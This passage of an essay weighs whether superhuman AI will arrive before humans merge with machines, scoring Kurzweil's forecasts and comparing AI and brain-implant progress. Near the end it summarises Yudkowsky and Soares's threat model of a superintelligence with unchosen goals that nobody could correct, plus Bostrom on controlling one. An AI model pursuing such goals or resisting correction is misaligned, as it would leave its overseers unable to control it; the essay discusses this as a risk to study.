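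Kurzweil sometimes uses a much looser idea of merger. In 2013 he called phones "brain extenders", and in November 2026 he told Fortune that putting language into a machine is already "a way of us expanding who we are". By that standard merger has already happened, so the prediction can't fail. But the prediction then no longer supports the claim about foresight, because everyone with a phone would count as merged, including people who forecast badly.

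### Scoring the predictions

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Of the 147 he counted, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers often quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86 percent.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by decade. He also interpreted his own wording generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers.

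In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. Luu was harsher still, using a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86 percent figure.

| Scorer | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
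|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 59, for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu's 7 percent is probably too low. If a prediction joined several claims with "and", Luu marked it wrong when any of them failed. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and the correct part about books didn't count. Luu also declined to score a prediction that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations per second, because Luu considered the measure too crude to mean much. But that prediction was technically true and close to Kurzweil's main subject.

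The percentages also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil was credited with one correct prediction out of two, although the change he predicted hadn't happened. Someone commenting on Armstrong's post pointed out that anyone can improve their score by adding obvious predictions. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

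Armstrong later ran a similar exercise on 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 12 percent of the volunteers' ratings were "true". Luu objected that the volunteers had skipped predictions as they pleased, which makes the total hard to interpret. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". Averaging moves the result toward the middle whenever raters disagree. If 25 people call a prediction true and 9 call it false, the average is about 2.1, or "weakly true". But averaging also makes a "false" result less likely, and 32 predictions still came out as false.

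For predictions of merger, the subjects Kurzweil got wrong matter more than his overall score. Another commenter on Armstrong's post, who had graded the earlier predictions, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* credits many of his long-range claims about computing power. It also describes how his claims grew, from a computer winning at chess in his 1990 book to humans merging with machines in his 1999 book.

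Kurzweil's forecasts have been most accurate for computing and software, which human-level AI mostly depends on, and least accurate for new hardware in living tissue, which a connection between brain and cloud needs. If both patterns continue, human-level AI will arrive roughly when he expects, and merger will come later than he predicts.

### Vinge's dates and his change of mind

Vinge made fewer dated predictions and allowed a wider range of dates. His window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. In the 1993 paper, Vinge also wrote that if the singularity did not happen, hardware improvement would slow in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and still thought a singularity the most likely outcome short of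 a catastrophe. A 25-year window is not hard to hit, but the prediction looks better now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century.

He was less consistent about the route. In 1993 he thought amplification was very likely easier than building an AI. In September 1998, in the mailing-list debate where Finney wrote about insects, Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while admitting that it was foolish to bet:

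1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", in which tiny networked computers are built into almost everything.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology gradually become a single global organism.

Vinge left the lower places in the ranking open. In the same message he agreed that amplification might develop slowly, though he thought it could then be explosive and might come out of research that hadn't seemed relevant. The ranking shows that he no longer considered amplification the most likely route, but not that he put a separate AI ahead of it, because AI isn't on the list.

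His 2010 notes come close to stating the proposal that enhanced humans could forecast beyond the singularity. He wrote that many enthusiasts find amplification comforting because someone who keeps getting smarter might find the singularity as "transparent and navigable" as earlier technological revolutions. He doubted that abrupt, extreme amplification would be especially safe, since "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". He also thought that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, and that in any partnership between people and networks the machine side had much more room to grow. He did expect people with near-term enhancements to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them, but that gives no reason to think they could predict the rest of a singularity.

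### What others expect

Bostrom was more definite in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought it unlikely that healthy people would use brain implants as enhancements any time soon. Surgery is risky, and people can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the head, because the eye already takes in millions of bits per second and much of the brain specializes in interpreting them. More data wouldn't help much unless the rest of the brain became better at using it, and replacing all the parts that use it would amount to building an artificial general intelligence. He added that each brain represents ideas in its own way, so engineers couldn't simply copy a concept from one brain to another. Trials since then haven't contradicted him, and a nasal spray like Subsense's would answer only his objection about surgery.

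Altman was more hopeful in his blog post *The Merge* (2017). He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the date of the merger fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media affects how they feel. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) treats the same trend as a warning that people are getting used to a push to digitize everything, including themselves.

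Altman argued for going further because two species competing to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He said merger was probably "our best-case scenario". But he thought it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and a person and a chatbot who are friends might still disagree. His argument is also about what people should want, and gives little reason to think that merger will come first.

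Musk's case for Neuralink assumes that AI will overtake people. At the company's 2019 presentation, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough interface would let them "go along for the ride". In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that people without disabilities might use such a device in eight to ten years, depending on regulators. The ten years end in 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its implant on patients.

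Two surveys of experts suggest that AI will arrive long before brain emulation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists and, in results published in 2025, found a median date of about 2125 for the first emulation of a human brain. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. AI researchers have since turned out to be too cautious. The neuroscientists may be too, since AI could speed up brain mapping, but in that case AI would still come first.

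Most Americans surveyed have said they don't want implants that enhance their thinking. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would let people process information far faster and more accurately. Only 13 percent thought its widespread use would be good for society, 56 percent thought it would be bad, and 78 percent wouldn't want one themselves. But 77 percent favored implants that help paralyzed people move. In a 2016 Pew survey, 66 percent said they wouldn't want an implant to improve their thinking. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant, so opinions may have changed. Still, such reluctance would slow merger much more than it slows AI, because using AI doesn't require surgery.

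### The pace of AI and the pace of implants

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

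A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

Implants have no measure equivalent to AI time horizons, but the number of neurons that researchers can record at once is a rough guide to progress. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million takes ten doublings, or 74 years. At their present pace, AI time horizons would double ten times in three years.

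Researchers can record far more neurons in mice with light than with electrodes, so the comparison underrates implants in that respect. But it also overrates their usefulness, because recording more neurons doesn't necessarily help the user. Between 2023 and 2026, speech implants became much more accurate but hardly any faster.

Kurzweil would reply that exponential growth always looks slow at first. He told Fortune that critics gave up on the Human Genome Project when it was 1 percent complete after seven years, although seven more annual doublings were enough to finish it. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on progress doubling every year. If interfaces were 1 percent of the way to what he wants and progress doubled every 7.4 years, they would need about 50 more years.

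Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. This is a good reason not to assume that AI forecasting will improve tenfold per year. But superhuman AI could still arrive before enhanced humans, because programming is a large part of building the next AI.

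Informed people disagree widely about dates. On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Even if full automation takes until then, engineers would have only about 14 years to get from today's speech implants to an interface that makes healthy people superintelligent.

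### What merged humans could foresee if they came second

Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human level by 2029 and that the first connections between the cortex and the cloud will follow in the 2030s. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he still expected the singularity in 2045. On this timetable, merged humans would enter a world that more capable machines had already been changing for years. To forecast it, they would have to predict what those machines would do next or ask them, which unmerged people could also do.

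Merged humans would also find it hard to catch up. Suppose an implant has a built-in AI model, and trials and approval take five years. If time horizons grow tenfold per year, the newest models by then can handle tasks 100,000 times as long as the implanted one can. Connecting the brain to the cloud avoids this delay because the user always gets the latest model, but anyone with a keyboard can use that model too.

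If merged humans came first, they could decide which machines to build and when, even if they didn't stay smarter than the machines. This would give them an advantage in forecasting, because people can often forecast what they control. In 2010 Vinge compared the coming variety of minds to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animals appeared in a geologically short time. He thought a major question was whether "first-movers" would prevent other kinds of mind from developing. If merged humans did this, the future would be easier for them to predict, though they would perhaps be greatly harming everyone else.

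### Enhancing humans first

Some people want to change the order deliberately. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose their goals precisely. A superintelligence made this way would probably pursue something that leaves no room for people.
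2. Nobody could correct it once it was powerful enough, so the first attempt has to work.
3. Today's researchers can't reliably tell a plan that will work from one that only sounds as if it will.
4. Governments should therefore stop the development of more capable AI everywhere. Scientists could use the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve the problem.

This plan requires less enhancement than merger does. The enhanced researchers would have to solve one very hard problem before anyone built a superintelligence, but they wouldn't have to match it or predict the world it would create. They could do this with biological enhancement alone.

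The obvious objection is that there is too little time. A child from an embryo selected today will turn 25 in 2052, 12 years after Erdil's median date for full automation, and no method of enhancing adults comes close to what the plan needs. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to the development of advanced AI because they know time is short. But the halt would probably have to last for decades and include every country able to build such systems. Vinge thought this was hopeless in 1993. He wrote that the competitive advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

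Enhanced researchers might also build a dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom considered this in 2014 and thought enhancement would probably still help. AI developers can make a lot of progress by trial and error, but controlling a superintelligence requires getting things right in advance, so greater intelligence should help more with control.

Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but found that he couldn't. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch, without that inheritance, might be much more benign. Yudkowsky and Soares fear such a mind because it needn't have inherited any human kindness either. People at least have long experience of human ambition and of restraining it, but those restraints depend on nobody being vastly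 more capable than everyone else.

Superior foresight could make an elite harder to restrain. A small group that could forecast markets, elections and wars much better than anyone else would profit most by keeping its forecasts secret. In Pew's 2021 survey, 57 percent of Americans thought brain chips would widen the gap between rich and poor. Enhancing a large part of the population would reduce the danger, but it would take even longer than enhancing a few researchers.
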